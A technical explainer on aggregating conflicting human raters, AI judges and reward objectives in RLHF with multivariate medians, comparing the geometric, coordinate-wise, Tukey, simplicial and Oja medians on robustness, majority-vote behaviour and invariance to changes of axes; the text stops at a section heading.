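# Combining conflicting raters and reward objectives in AI training with multivariate medians

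## What has to be combined, and how judgements become points

A multivariate median combines several points in a space of two or more dimensions into one central point, much as the ordinary median reduces a list of numbers to its middle value. Its main advantage over an average, which the ordinary median shares, is that a few extreme inputs cannot move the result arbitrarily far. This is useful in AI training because language models usually learn from many sources of judgement, including paid annotators, other AI models acting as judges, and separate objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and these judgements conflict. Here, "rater" means any of these sources.

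### From comparisons to a single reward

Human judgements usually shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes it, annotators first compare pairs of responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model then learns to predict those choices by giving each response a single score. Finally, the language model learns to produce responses that get high scores.

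Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the numbers to the choices. If r(y) is the reward of response y, then

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The predicted split of choices depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, the predicted split is even. With a gap of 1, y is expected to get 73% of choices, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty for each recorded choice as log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The penalty is close to zero when the winner's reward is well above the loser's, and it keeps growing as the winner's reward falls further below the loser's.

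Suppose two raters out of three prefer response y to another response. If nothing else constrains the two rewards, the best-fitting gap between them is the one that predicts a two-thirds preference for y, which is ln 2, or about 0.69. The last stage of RLHF amplifies this preference. It trains the language model to earn high reward and penalises it for moving away from its starting probabilities. The best trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(β × reward), up to a common factor, where β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. With β = 5, a gap of ln 2 multiplies the odds in favour of y by 32. A model that began by giving the two responses equally often now gives y about 97% of the time, even though one rater in three preferred the other response.

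### Error, or a difference of values

Whether that outcome is a success depends on why the third rater disagreed. The Bradley–Terry model is commonly interpreted as assuming that there is one true reward, which raters perceive imperfectly. Under that interpretation, the third rater made a mistake, and the ratings are combined in order to outvote such mistakes. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) object that people also legitimately disagree because they have different values or priorities, and that in such cases there is no shared truth to recover.

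Real data contains both errors and differences in values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotators whose standards drift over time and annotators who mistake length for helpfulness, which are plainly errors. It also describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical setting but irritates people in casual conversation. In these cases nobody is wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. Some topics may still have something close to a shared answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accepts that a single standard may hold for model safety, but not for tasks where ideas of right behaviour differ across cultures and beliefs. *RLHF May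 Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that annotators sometimes choose without any underlying preference, so some of their choices reflect neither an error nor a value.

Pooling raters' answers can hide differences between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that a family of models can explain every individual and still fail to explain the population. For example, suppose half the raters assign rewards 0, 4 and 8 to responses x, y and z, and the other half are indifferent among all three. Each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the pooled data, y beats x 74% of the time and z beats y 74% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two rates would predict that z beats x 89% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because the indifferent raters choose z over x only half the time.

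Asking raters the same question twice would help to distinguish carelessness from differences in values, since careless answers tend to change more between askings. But a rater with a fixed bias is also consistent, so consistency alone doesn't prove that a disagreement deserves respect. The goal of combining the ratings also depends on the kind of disagreement. If the question has a correct answer, the combined result should be close to it even when some raters are badly wrong. If it has none, the result should be judged by how many raters it overrides. Medians can help with both goals, but the arguments are separate, and one can hold where the other fails.

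### Three ways to turn a judgement into a point

A median is computed from points, so raters' clicks on the better of two responses must first be converted into points. There are three common ways to do this, and halfspaces are important in all of them. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In symbols, it is the set of points p with u·p ≤ c, for some direction u and threshold c. What it means for many raters to lie in one halfspace depends on what the points represent.

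The most direct representation is the *score vector*, which lists one rater's scores for one response on several attributes. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) uses score vectors for panels of AI judges. Each judge reads a rubric, the prompt and the response, then writes an assessment. A parser, which is a small program, extracts a vector of four or five scores from the text. The method assumes that every response has a true score vector and that a competent judge reports it with some random error, so it treats disagreement between judges as error. A halfspace of score vectors contains the raters for whom one score, or a weighted total of several, falls on one side of a threshold. Examples are "helpfulness at most 3" and "twice the helpfulness plus the harmlessness is at most 8".

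An *ideal point* records something else, namely the outcome a rater would like best. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the model for human preference judgements, and Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, brought it to AI alignment. A rater with ideal point a prefers x to y when x is closer to a. With ordinary straight-line distance, squaring both sides and cancelling the common term leaves

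2a·(y − x) < |y|² − |x|²,

which is linear in a. The ideal points that favour x therefore fill a halfspace, whose boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from x to y. To hold a majority vote between two outcomes is to draw that bisector and count the raters on each side.

The approach depends on distance matching what people find similar. Chen and colleagues call this a strong assumption for straight-line distance inside a language model's own representation, and their system learns a transformation of the space in which the assumption fits better. The system also describes each rater's ideal point as a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes, so it can locate a new rater from a handful of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects the method to political science and psychometrics, which have long used ideal points to describe people who disagree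 along a few dimensions.

The remaining representation, the *weight vector*, is closest to how reward models work internally. Ge, Halpern and colleagues described it in 2024 under the name linear social choice. Each response y has a known feature vector φ(y), and each rater has a vector θ of weights on those features. The rater's reward for y is the inner product θ·φ(y), the sum of each feature times its weight. Halpern and colleagues relate the model to a common design in which a pretrained language model supplies the features and training fits only a final linear layer. They call this a convenient special case, since in many systems training also changes the features.

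Suppose response a has features φ(a) = (5, 1) and response b has φ(b) = (2, 4), where the first number is helpfulness and the second is harmlessness. A rater with weights (2, 1) gives them rewards of 11 and 8 and picks a. A rater with weights (1, 2) gives them 7 and 10 and picks b. A rater with weight vector θ prefers a when θ·(φ(a) − φ(b)) is positive. Here the difference in features is (3, −3), so raters prefer a exactly when they weight helpfulness more than harmlessness. The line where the two weights are equal divides the space of weight vectors into two halfspaces, one for raters who choose a and one for those who choose b. Every pair of responses with different features makes such a cut, which passes through the origin perpendicular to the difference in features. Comparisons can reveal at most the direction of a rater's weight vector, not its length, because doubling all the weights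 changes none of the rater's choices.

They often reveal much less, because a single comparison gives only one bit of information, which side of one cut a rater is on. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that alignment datasets typically do not record which rater gave which answer. They prove two results for a large population of raters, with weight vectors of length one and response pairs varied enough to cut the space in any direction. One comparison per rater is enough to estimate the population's average weight vector, but it cannot reveal how widely raters spread around that average. Two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution. A median depends on more than the average, so a trainer who wants a median of weight vectors generally has to ask each rater more than once and record which answers came from the same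 rater.

### Objectives as coordinates and as voters

Helpfulness appeared above as a feature of a response and as an attribute that a judge scores. In both cases it is an axis of the space, and the raters are the points. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, combining the raters one axis at a time is sound only if their preferences are separable, meaning that what a rater wants on one criterion does not depend on the outcome on another. The chapter adds that separability often fails, because a highly helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

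An objective can also serve as a rater. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each written principle, such as "prefer the more harmless response", as a voter that compares two responses and picks one. In the space of weight vectors, the helpfulness objective is the point (1, 0) and harmlessness is (0, 1). Given responses a = (5, 1) and b = (2, 4), helpfulness favors a and harmlessness favors b.

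Treating a new objective as a coordinate adds a dimension without changing the number of raters, while treating it as a voter adds a vote. Two objectives that measure nearly the same thing therefore get two votes between them if they are treated as voters. With only two objectives as equal voters, every conflict is a tie, so at least three are needed before one side can outnumber the other.

Treating objectives as voters also exposes a weakness of ordinary reward fitting. If response A is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than B, the reward should rank A above B. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry penalty can nonetheless rank B above A. The fit uses one set of weights for all the comparisons, so large or frequent differences over which voters conflict can dominate it and reverse the ranking of two responses that differ only slightly,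 even when every voter agrees on which is better. Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failure persists when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of fixed width. Fitting a reward therefore already combines the voters by a rule, which under idealised conditions is a version of the voting rule known as the Borda count, and this rule has drawbacks that its users did not choose.

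### Three raters and their average

One small example is enough to show most of the difficulties. Three raters score a response from 0 to 6 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, in that order:

- rater A reports (0, 0);
- rater B reports (6, 0);
- rater C reports (0, 6).

B finds the response as helpful as possible and entirely unsafe, C finds it safe and useless, and A finds it neither helpful nor safe. If A is an AI judge, its (0, 0) could also be the result of malformed output, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Acharya and colleagues describe parsers that record all zeros whenever a judge's output is malformed. On one of their benchmarks, this happened in 3.4% of cases on average, and in 33% of cases for the smallest judge on the benchmark's multilingual prompts.

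The mean of the three reports is ((0 + 6 + 0)/3, (0 + 0 + 6)/3) = (2, 2). If A changes its report to (6, 6), the mean moves to (4, 4). This is a third of the distance A moved, and a large share of the scale for one rater. If B's parser reads 600 where the judge wrote 6, the mean becomes (200, 2), and larger errors can move it arbitrarily far. Acharya and colleagues prove more generally that if any judge on a panel fails some fraction of the time, no fixed bound on the bias of the average holds for every possible kind of failure. Adding judges does not restore a bound, because a large enough error outweighs any number of them.

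The proof relies on scores outside the scale. If a parser clips every score to the range 0 to 6, one rater among n can move each coordinate of the mean by at most 6/n. That is negligible with a thousand annotators, where only a sizeable bloc could do damage, but with three AI judges, the panel size Acharya and colleagues use in many of their experiments, one judge can still move each coordinate by up to 2 points.

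### Majority votes on a line

If raters disagree because their values differ, there is no true score for the mean to estimate, and the natural test of an outcome is whether a majority would prefer another. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. When the options lie on a line, a Condorcet winner exists under mild conditions.

The conditions concern the shape of preferences. A rater has single-peaked preferences if one position on the line is the rater's favourite and the rater likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose three raters have single-peaked preferences about the length of an answer, with favourites of 100, 200 and 900 words. A 200-word answer beats any longer one with the votes of the first two raters, and any shorter one with the votes of the last two. The same argument shows that, for any odd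 number of raters with single-peaked preferences, the median rater's favourite outcome beats any alternative. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, credit this result to the economist Duncan Black.

The mean of the three favourites is 400 words, which loses to 200 by two votes to one. If the third rater claims to want 9,000 words, the mean jumps to 3,100 but the median stays at 200. Raters need to report only their favourites because, as Nehring and Puppe (2023) observe in *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, the median of the favourites is the Condorcet winner whatever the rest of each rater's single-peaked preferences look like.

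Black's argument depends on an ordering of the outcomes along which every rater's preferences rise to one peak and then fall. RLHF also orders outcomes on a line, since a reward is a single number. But the reward model learns that ordering from the raters' votes, and some raters' preferences may not have a single peak along it.

### Majority votes in the plane

Now suppose each of the three reports is that rater's ideal point, so A likes the outcome (0, 0) best, B likes (6, 0) and C likes (0, 6). Between any two outcomes, each rater votes for the closer one. The table gives the squared distance from each rater's ideal point to four possible outcomes.

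| Outcome | Rater A, at (0, 0) | Rater B, at (6, 0) | Rater C, at (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 16 | 40 |

B and C prefer the mean, (2, 2), to (0, 0). A and B prefer (2, 1) to (2, 2), and they also prefer (2, 0) to (2, 1). But A and C prefer (0, 0) to (2, 0). These four majority votes, each decided two to one, form a cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent.

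For every other outcome on the scale, a majority of raters also prefers some alternative. If the harmlessness score is above zero, A and B prefer lowering it to zero, because both want zero harmlessness. If harmlessness is already zero but helpfulness is not, A and C prefer lowering helpfulness to zero. That leaves only (0, 0), which loses to (3, 3) with the votes of B and C. The same is true of any three ideal points that do not lie on one line. Every outcome lies off at least one of the three lines through a pair of ideal points, and moving it perpendicularly onto that line brings it closer to both points.

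A reward model cannot represent such a cycle. If the raters compare only (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 0), each outcome wins one comparison two to one and loses the other by the same margin. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts even odds in every comparison.

Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a group of raters has a Condorcet winner. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates his condition for smooth preferences: if at most one rater's ideal point is at the winning outcome, all the other raters must pair off so that the two in each pair want to move the outcome in exactly opposite directions. Five raters with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 6), (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) satisfy this condition, and (3, 3) is a Condorcet winner. If the second rater's ideal point moves from (6, 6) to (6, 5),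 the symmetry breaks and (3.1, 2.88) beats (3, 3) by three votes to two. The paper also shows that a Condorcet winner can exist without this symmetry when several raters share an ideal point. In the extreme case, a point that is ideal for more than half of the raters wins every vote. Without that kind of agreement, McKelvey and colleagues expect Condorcet winners to be rare.

When there is no winner, the cycles tend to be very large. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that under weak assumptions about preferences, a chain of majority votes in several dimensions can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore steer the outcome nearly anywhere, even to a point that every voter likes less than some alternative. In the example, (6, 6) is such a point because all three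 raters are closer to (3, 3), but a long enough chain of two-to-one votes can still reach it if the chain may pass through any point in the plane.

That theorem describes what a determined agenda-setter could do. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that it makes majority rule look worse than it is. Using a geometric analysis, they find that majority votes move an outcome towards the centre of the voters much more easily than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end in the central area. The centre is therefore a reasonable place to look for a compromise, even though points there can lose votes too. A central point is better the smaller the majority that can form against it.

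## The multivariate medians and how they differ

On a line, the median is the middle value, has the smallest total distance to the raters' points, and divides the raters as evenly as any point can. In two or more dimensions, these descriptions generally give different points. Welk (2019), in *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis*, traces each multivariate median back to the description it extends.

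### The three main medians

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the raters' points in d dimensions. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately:

m = (median of the first coordinates, …, median of the d-th coordinates).

According to Welk, the coordinate-wise median goes back at least to 1902, when Hayford applied it to geographical coordinates to find an approximate centre of the US population. In the earlier example, with A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 6), two of the three raters give a 0 on each attribute, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which is A's point.

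The *geometric median* is the point m with the smallest total straight-line distance to the raters:

|m − x₁| + … + |m − xₙ|.

The example is symmetric in the two attributes, so the minimum lies on the diagonal, at some point (t, t). The total distance from there is

√2·t + 2√((6 − t)² + t²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives t² − 6t + 6 = 0, whose solution inside the triangle is t = 3 − √3, or about 1.27. The total distance is 11.59 at (1.27, 1.27), compared with 11.77 at the mean, (2, 2), and 12 at (0, 0).

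One can picture each rater pulling on the point with one unit of force, however far away the rater is. The geometric median is the point where the pulls balance. In any triangle whose angles are all below 120°, including this one, the directions from that point to the three corners are 120° apart. If B's score of 6 becomes 600, the geometric median therefore moves only to about (1.73, 2.97), while the mean moves to (200, 2).

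The coordinate-wise median also balances pulls, but each rater pulls with one unit along each axis separately, so a rater who differs from the median on both attributes pulls with a combined force of √2, or about 1.41. Acharya and colleagues chose the geometric median for their panels of AI judges partly because it treats the attributes jointly. In their example, the true score is (2.5, 2.5) out of 5, and a faulty judge reports (0, 5). Each number is plausible on its own, but the pair is far from the truth. The geometric median limits that judge's total pull to one unit. With three sound judges close to the truth, though, either median would stay near them.

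The *Tukey median* extends the idea of an even split. It relies on halfspace depth, which is the smallest share of raters in any closed halfspace containing a point p. In symbols,

depth(p) = the minimum, over all directions u, of the share of raters with u·xᵢ ≤ u·p.

In the plane, the Tukey depth of a point p is the smallest number of raters on either side of any line through p, counting raters on the line itself. A Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. *Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) gives an equivalent definition, in which the depth of p is the smallest share of raters that a linear classifier must misclassify if it has to put p on one side and the raters on the other.

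In the example, a line through (2, 2) can separate any one rater from the other two, but no line through (2, 2) has all three raters strictly on one side. The point (2, 2) therefore has depth 1/3, as does every other point in the triangle, including its edges and corners. Points outside have depth 0, because a line can separate them from all the raters. Every point of the triangle is therefore a Tukey median, so with three raters the rule excludes only the points outside it. Merkle (2009), in *Jensen's inequality for multivariate medians*, works through such a triangle and its counterparts in d dimensions, where d + 1 raters form the corners.

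Merkle also shows that the same scheme produces the coordinate-wise median when one counts only the halfspaces whose boundaries are parallel to the axes. By that count, (0, 0) has a depth of 2/3, because each side of every such line through it contains at least two of the three raters, including any on the line itself. But the line through (0, 0) on which the two scores add up to zero has B and C together on one side. The coordinate-wise median is thus central on any single attribute but can be extreme on a combination of attributes.

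### Two further medians and the problem of ties

The *simplicial median*, which Liu proposed in 1990, is a point with the greatest simplicial depth. In the plane, a point's simplicial depth is the share of triangles formed by three raters that contain the point. A central point lies between many of the raters, so it falls inside many of these triangles. In d dimensions, the triangles are replaced by simplices, the simplest flat-sided solids, which have d + 1 corners and are tetrahedra in three dimensions.

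The *Oja median*, from 1983, minimises total area instead of the total distance that the geometric median minimises. In the plane, each pair of raters forms a triangle with the candidate point m, and the Oja median is the m for which these triangles have the smallest total area. In d dimensions, it minimises the total volume of the simplices that m forms with every set of d raters.

Both rules also produce ties among A, B and C. Only one triangle has raters at its corners, and every point in it has the same simplicial depth. For the Oja median, a candidate inside the triangle splits it into three smaller ones whose areas always add up to 18, while a candidate outside gives a larger total. Welk notes that the Oja median of three points not on a line is the entire triangle.

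A training pipeline usually needs a single point, so a Tukey median needs a tie-break. A natural choice is the centroid (centre of mass) of the tied region. Here the centroid is (2, 2), which is also the mean of the three reports, so it is as sensitive as the mean. If B's score becomes 600, the triangle stretches and its centroid moves to (200, 2), even though the points that lie in both the old and new triangles remain Tukey medians.

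Ties become less of a problem as the number of raters grows. Suppose a fourth rater at (6, 6) completes a square. The diagonals cross at (3, 3), which has a depth of 1/2 and is the only Tukey median, as well as the geometric median and the Oja median. If the fourth rater is instead strictly inside the triangle, all three rules select that rater's point as the unique outcome, wherever in the triangle it is. One rater who falls between the others on a small panel can therefore determine the result. In large samples from populations with elliptical contours, such as a normal distribution, the tied region typically shrinks faster than 1/√n and is soon smaller than the ordinary sampling error. The choice of tie-break therefore hardly matters for thousands of annotators drawn from such a population, though it does matter for three AI judges.

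The geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to the raters, is unique unless all the raters are on one line. In that case it is the ordinary median, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes, so an even number of raters can leave an interval of equally good points. The coordinate-wise median is unique when the number of raters is odd, but an even number can leave a box of tied points. For instance, if two raters are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), every point of the unit square is tied.

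### What a measure of depth should satisfy

Halfspace depth and simplicial depth both rank points from the centre of the raters outwards, and statisticians have proposed many other rankings of this kind. Zuo and Serfling (2000), in *General Notions of Statistical Depth Function*, compared them against four properties that Liu had first studied for simplicial depth:

- **Affine invariance.** The depth of a point does not depend on the coordinate system or on the units of measurement.
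- **Maximality at the centre.** If the raters are symmetric about a unique centre, depth is greatest there.
- **Monotonicity.** Depth never rises as a point moves away from the deepest point along a straight line.
- **Vanishing at infinity.** Depth approaches zero as a point moves infinitely far away.

Halfspace depth has all four properties. To show monotonicity, suppose q lies between the deepest point and p. Any halfspace that contains q but not the deepest point has a smaller, parallel halfspace inside it that contains p. The smallest count of raters in any halfspace containing p therefore cannot exceed the smallest count for q.

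Simplicial depth has all four properties for continuous distributions with suitable symmetry, but it can fail for finite sets of points, and a panel of raters always gives a finite set. One of Zuo and Serfling's counterexamples uses five equally weighted values, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. On a line, simplicial depth counts the intervals between pairs of values that contain a point. Of the ten intervals, six contain 0.5 and seven contain 1, so depth rises as a point moves from 0.5 to 1, away from the centre at 0. Zuo and Serfling also found a finite case in two dimensions where the greatest depth is not at the centre of symmetry.

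For the geometric median, Zuo and Serfling define the depth of a point as 1/(1 + its average distance to the raters), which is greatest where the average distance is smallest. This depth has the last three properties but lacks affine invariance. The same is true of the version that uses city-block distance (the sum of the differences along each axis), whose depth is greatest at the coordinate-wise median. For the Oja median, they replace average distance with average simplex volume, divided by a measure of the raters' spread so that units cancel. That depth has all four properties when the raters are symmetric about a centre in the ordinary sense.

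Halfspace depth and the depth on which the Oja median is based do best on these criteria. Zuo and Serfling prefer halfspace depth because the Oja median has a breakdown point of zero, so a vanishingly small share of corrupted inputs can move it arbitrarily far. But their four properties concern how points are ranked, and a rule can have the last three and still give a result that goes against a preference every rater shares.

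### Unanimous preferences and the convex hull

The previous section treated objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters in the space of weight vectors. With honesty as a third objective, the voters are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On each feature, two of the three voters have a weight of 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). A reward with these weights gives every response the same score, even when one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and all three voters prefer it.

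With slightly different weights, the coordinate-wise median can reverse a unanimous preference instead of only producing a tie. Suppose each voter also gives a weight of −0.1 to the two features outside its own objective, so that the first voter is at (1, −0.1, −0.1). The coordinate-wise median is now (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1). If response y is one point better than y′ on all three features, every voter gives y a reward that is 0.8 higher, but the median weights give it a reward that is 0.3 lower.

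The median fails here because it lies outside the *convex hull* of the raters' points, the set of all weighted averages of those points with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the plane, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For any point m in the hull, the inner product u·m is a weighted average of the raters' values u·xᵢ. If all of those values are positive, so is u·m, so using m as the combined weights preserves every unanimous preference.

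Falling outside the hull is also a defect when the points are ideal points or score vectors. If m is outside the hull of the raters' ideal points, the nearest point of the hull is closer to every rater's ideal point, so all of them would prefer it. In the example with zeros, moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) reduces each rater's distance from 1 to about 0.82. For score vectors, (0, 0, 0) gives a total score of zero, although every judge reported a total of one.

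With an odd number of raters, this cannot happen in two dimensions. Suppose every rater's total for a response were higher than the total of the coordinate-wise median. More than half the raters are at or below the median on the first attribute, and more than half are at or below it on the second. Two majorities always share at least one member, and that rater's total cannot be higher than the median's, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any weighted total. In three dimensions there are three majorities, and they need not all share a member. In the example with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each feature gets a weight of 0 from two voters, but no voter gives all three features a weight of 0.

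*Intuitive norms are Euclidean* (Moran, Shlimovich and Yehudayoff, 2025) proves a more general version for medians that minimise total distance under any norm. In the plane, at least one minimiser always lies in the hull. In three or more dimensions, only straight-line distance and its linearly stretched versions guarantee this. City-block distance is not one of them, so the coordinate-wise median can lie outside the hull in three or more dimensions.

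The geometric median and the Tukey median both stay in the convex hull of the raters' points. If a point m is outside the hull, a flat boundary separates it from all the raters. Moving m a small step straight towards that boundary brings it closer to every rater and lowers the total distance, so m cannot be a geometric median. The halfspace on m's side of the boundary contains no raters, so m has Tukey depth zero. Each rater's own point has a depth of at least 1/n, so m cannot be a Tukey median either.

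With the three objectives at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which weights them equally. The Tukey medians are all the points in the convex hull of the objectives, which means every set of non-negative weights that add up to one. They include (1, 0, 0), which ignores honesty and harmlessness, so staying in the hull is only a minimum requirement, and the mean also meets it.

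Some lists of desirable properties do not require a median to lie in the convex hull of the data. *Deepest Voting* (Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues, 2021) treats each voter's grades for several candidates as a point and elects the candidate with the highest grade at the deepest point. It requires only that if all voters give a candidate the same grade, the deepest point has that grade too, and it notes that a point outside the hull can meet this condition. The coordinate-wise median meets it, provided each coordinate's median is unique, because the median of identical grades is that grade.

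### What happens when the axes change

Attributes often come in arbitrary units, such as harmlessness scored out of 6 in one rubric and out of 60 in another. A trainer may also replace the attributes with arbitrary independent combinations of them ("mixing" in the table). A median is *equivariant* under such a change if computing it in the new coordinates gives the old median converted to those coordinates. In the table, "same" means that the result describes the same outcome before and after the change.

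| Median | Unique? | Always in the hull? | One axis rescaled | Axes rotated | Axes mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | With an odd number of raters | Guaranteed only in one or two dimensions, with an odd number of raters | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Geometric | Unless the raters are on one line | Yes | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Tukey | Not always | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
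| Simplicial | Not always | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
| Oja | Not always | In the plane, unless the raters are on one line | Same | Same | Same |

Changing the units of one score can move the geometric median. Suppose the rubric for A, B and C marks harmlessness out of 60 instead of 6. C's point becomes (0, 60), and the other two stay where they are. The geometric median moves from (1.27, 1.27) to about (2.68, 1.72), which is (2.68, 0.17) on the old scale. Gaps in harmlessness now count ten times as much in the distances, so the point with the smallest total distance has a harmlessness score very close to the 0 that A and B both gave, and a helpfulness score nearly midway between theirs. A filter that blocks responses scoring below 1 out of 6 on harmlessness would pass this response under the old rubric and block it under the new one, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

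Stretching an axis does not change which point is the Tukey median, because depth depends only on which side of each line the raters are on. Each line becomes another line, with every rater still on the same side. The point (2, 2) becomes (2, 20), and its depth is still 1/3. The centroid of the tied region moves in the same way, so using it to break ties does not depend on units either. Choosing the tied point closest to some target generally does depend on units.

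The coordinate-wise median also survives the change to 60 points. Because it depends only on the order of the scores on each attribute, it survives even uneven changes of scale that preserve that order. This is useful if the step from 1 to 2 on a rubric means something different from the step from 4 to 5. The Tukey median lacks this advantage because an uneven stretch can bend straight lines.

The coordinate-wise median's weakness is that its result can change when the axes are rotated. Suppose a trainer replaces helpfulness and harmlessness with their sum, as a measure of overall quality, and their difference, as a measure of which one dominates. This rotates the axes by 45° and enlarges the scale evenly. The raters' sums are 0, 6 and 6, with a median of 6, and their differences are 0, 6 and −6, with a median of 0. A sum of 6 and a difference of 0 correspond to the point (3, 3), whereas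 the original axes gave (0, 0). Whoever designs the rubric can therefore move the outcome from A's point to the midpoint between B and C without changing any rater's opinion.

Some papers call a property "affine" when it covers only some affine transformations. An affine transformation is any reversible combination of shifting, rotating, rescaling and mixing the axes, and a rule is affine equivariant if applying any such transformation to its inputs changes its output in the same way. Acharya and colleagues list "affine equivariance" among the properties of the geometric median, but their proof covers only shifts, rotations and reflections. The geometric median is also equivariant under an equal rescaling of all axes, but Welk notes that this is not true of any larger group of transformations. *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016) gives the example of a star-shaped set of points whose geometric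 median is at its centre. After an affine transformation, the geometric median of the transformed points is no longer at the transformed centre. In work on voting, Aubin, Rolland and colleagues (2026) use the term even more loosely in *Deepest voting on rankings*, where "affine invariance" covers only shifts and one common change of scale.

### Affine equivariance in small panels

A standard way to make the geometric median affine equivariant is to transform the points so that their attributes are uncorrelated and have equal spread, take the geometric median, and then reverse the transformation. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) credits this technique to Chakraborty and Chaudhuri, who first applied it to the coordinate-wise median.

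For three raters whose ratings are not on a line, however, Welk points out that the repaired geometric median is always the mean. The transformation turns any triangle into an equilateral one, whose geometric median is its centre. Reversing the transformation takes that centre to the centroid of the original triangle, which is the mean of the three ratings.

This is unavoidable for any affine-equivariant rule that ignores who gave which report and always returns a single point. For any such triangle, some affine transformation moves A to B, B to C and C to A. The set of three points stays the same, so the rule must return a point that the transformation leaves in place. The only such point is the centroid, which is the mean of the three reports. The same argument applies to any panel of up to d + 1 raters in d dimensions, unless their points fall into a special alignment, such as three on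 a line.

A panel of three AI judges scoring four or five attributes is well within that limit. The Tukey median avoids the argument only because it returns a whole region, and any affine-equivariant way of choosing one point from that region gives the mean again. The Oja median is undefined because three judges are too few to form the simplices it measures. A trainer with a panel this small therefore cannot get a result that is both independent of the choice of axes and resistant to a single extreme score.

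### Which changes of axes matter

Whether a trainer needs full affine equivariance depends on what the points represent. If they are raters' ideal points, each rater is assumed to prefer outcomes closer to their own point in straight-line distance. Stretching one axis can change which of two outcomes is closer, so it can change the preferences as well as the units. Rotations and shifts preserve the preferences, and the geometric median rotates and shifts with the points.

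Score vectors are less clear-cut. Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues argue that grades do not need full affine invariance, because the result should not depend on whether all the grades run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 20, but arbitrarily mixing the grades of different candidates makes no sense. This argument is convincing when every score uses the same scale and a point means roughly the same thing on each attribute. It is weaker when one attribute is a mark out of 5 and another is a probability or a word count. Welk considers the geometric median unsound for quantities without a common unit, because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of relative scales, and suggests the coordinate-wise median as a more plausible option. With three or more attributes, though, the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the hull.

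The case for affine equivariance is strongest for weight vectors. If a trainer divides a feature by ten and multiplies every rater's weight on it by ten, no reward or preference changes. More generally, the features inside a language model have no natural units or axes, and any invertible mixing of them can be matched by a change of weights that leaves all rewards the same.

Rescaling a feature can still change the geometric median. Suppose A, B and C are now weight vectors used to score the earlier responses a, with features (5, 1), and b, with features (2, 4). B prefers a, C prefers b by the same margin, and A, with weights of zero, is indifferent. The geometric median weights, (1.27, 1.27), reflect this split fairly by giving both responses a reward of about 7.6. If the trainer first divides the harmlessness feature by ten, the median weights convert back to (2.68, 0.17), and the rewards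 become 13.6 for a and 6.1 for b. Dividing the helpfulness feature by ten instead would favour b just as strongly. The centroid of the Tukey medians gives a tie in all three cases.

Weight vectors also need a convention for their length, because comparisons determine only their direction. If all the weights are positive, a trainer could make each rater's weights add up to one or set each rater's weight on helpfulness to one. Switching between these conventions stretches some parts of the space more than others, and with three or more features it can change the direction of the geometric median. The directions of the Tukey medians stay the same, because the switch is a projective transformation, the kind that relates two photographs of the same flat surface from different angles. Welk shows that the Tukey median follows any such transformation that sends no point of the hull to infinity. This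 result does not cover scaling every weight vector to a length of one, which puts the points on a sphere and so is not a projective transformation.

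## How large a majority can still oppose the result

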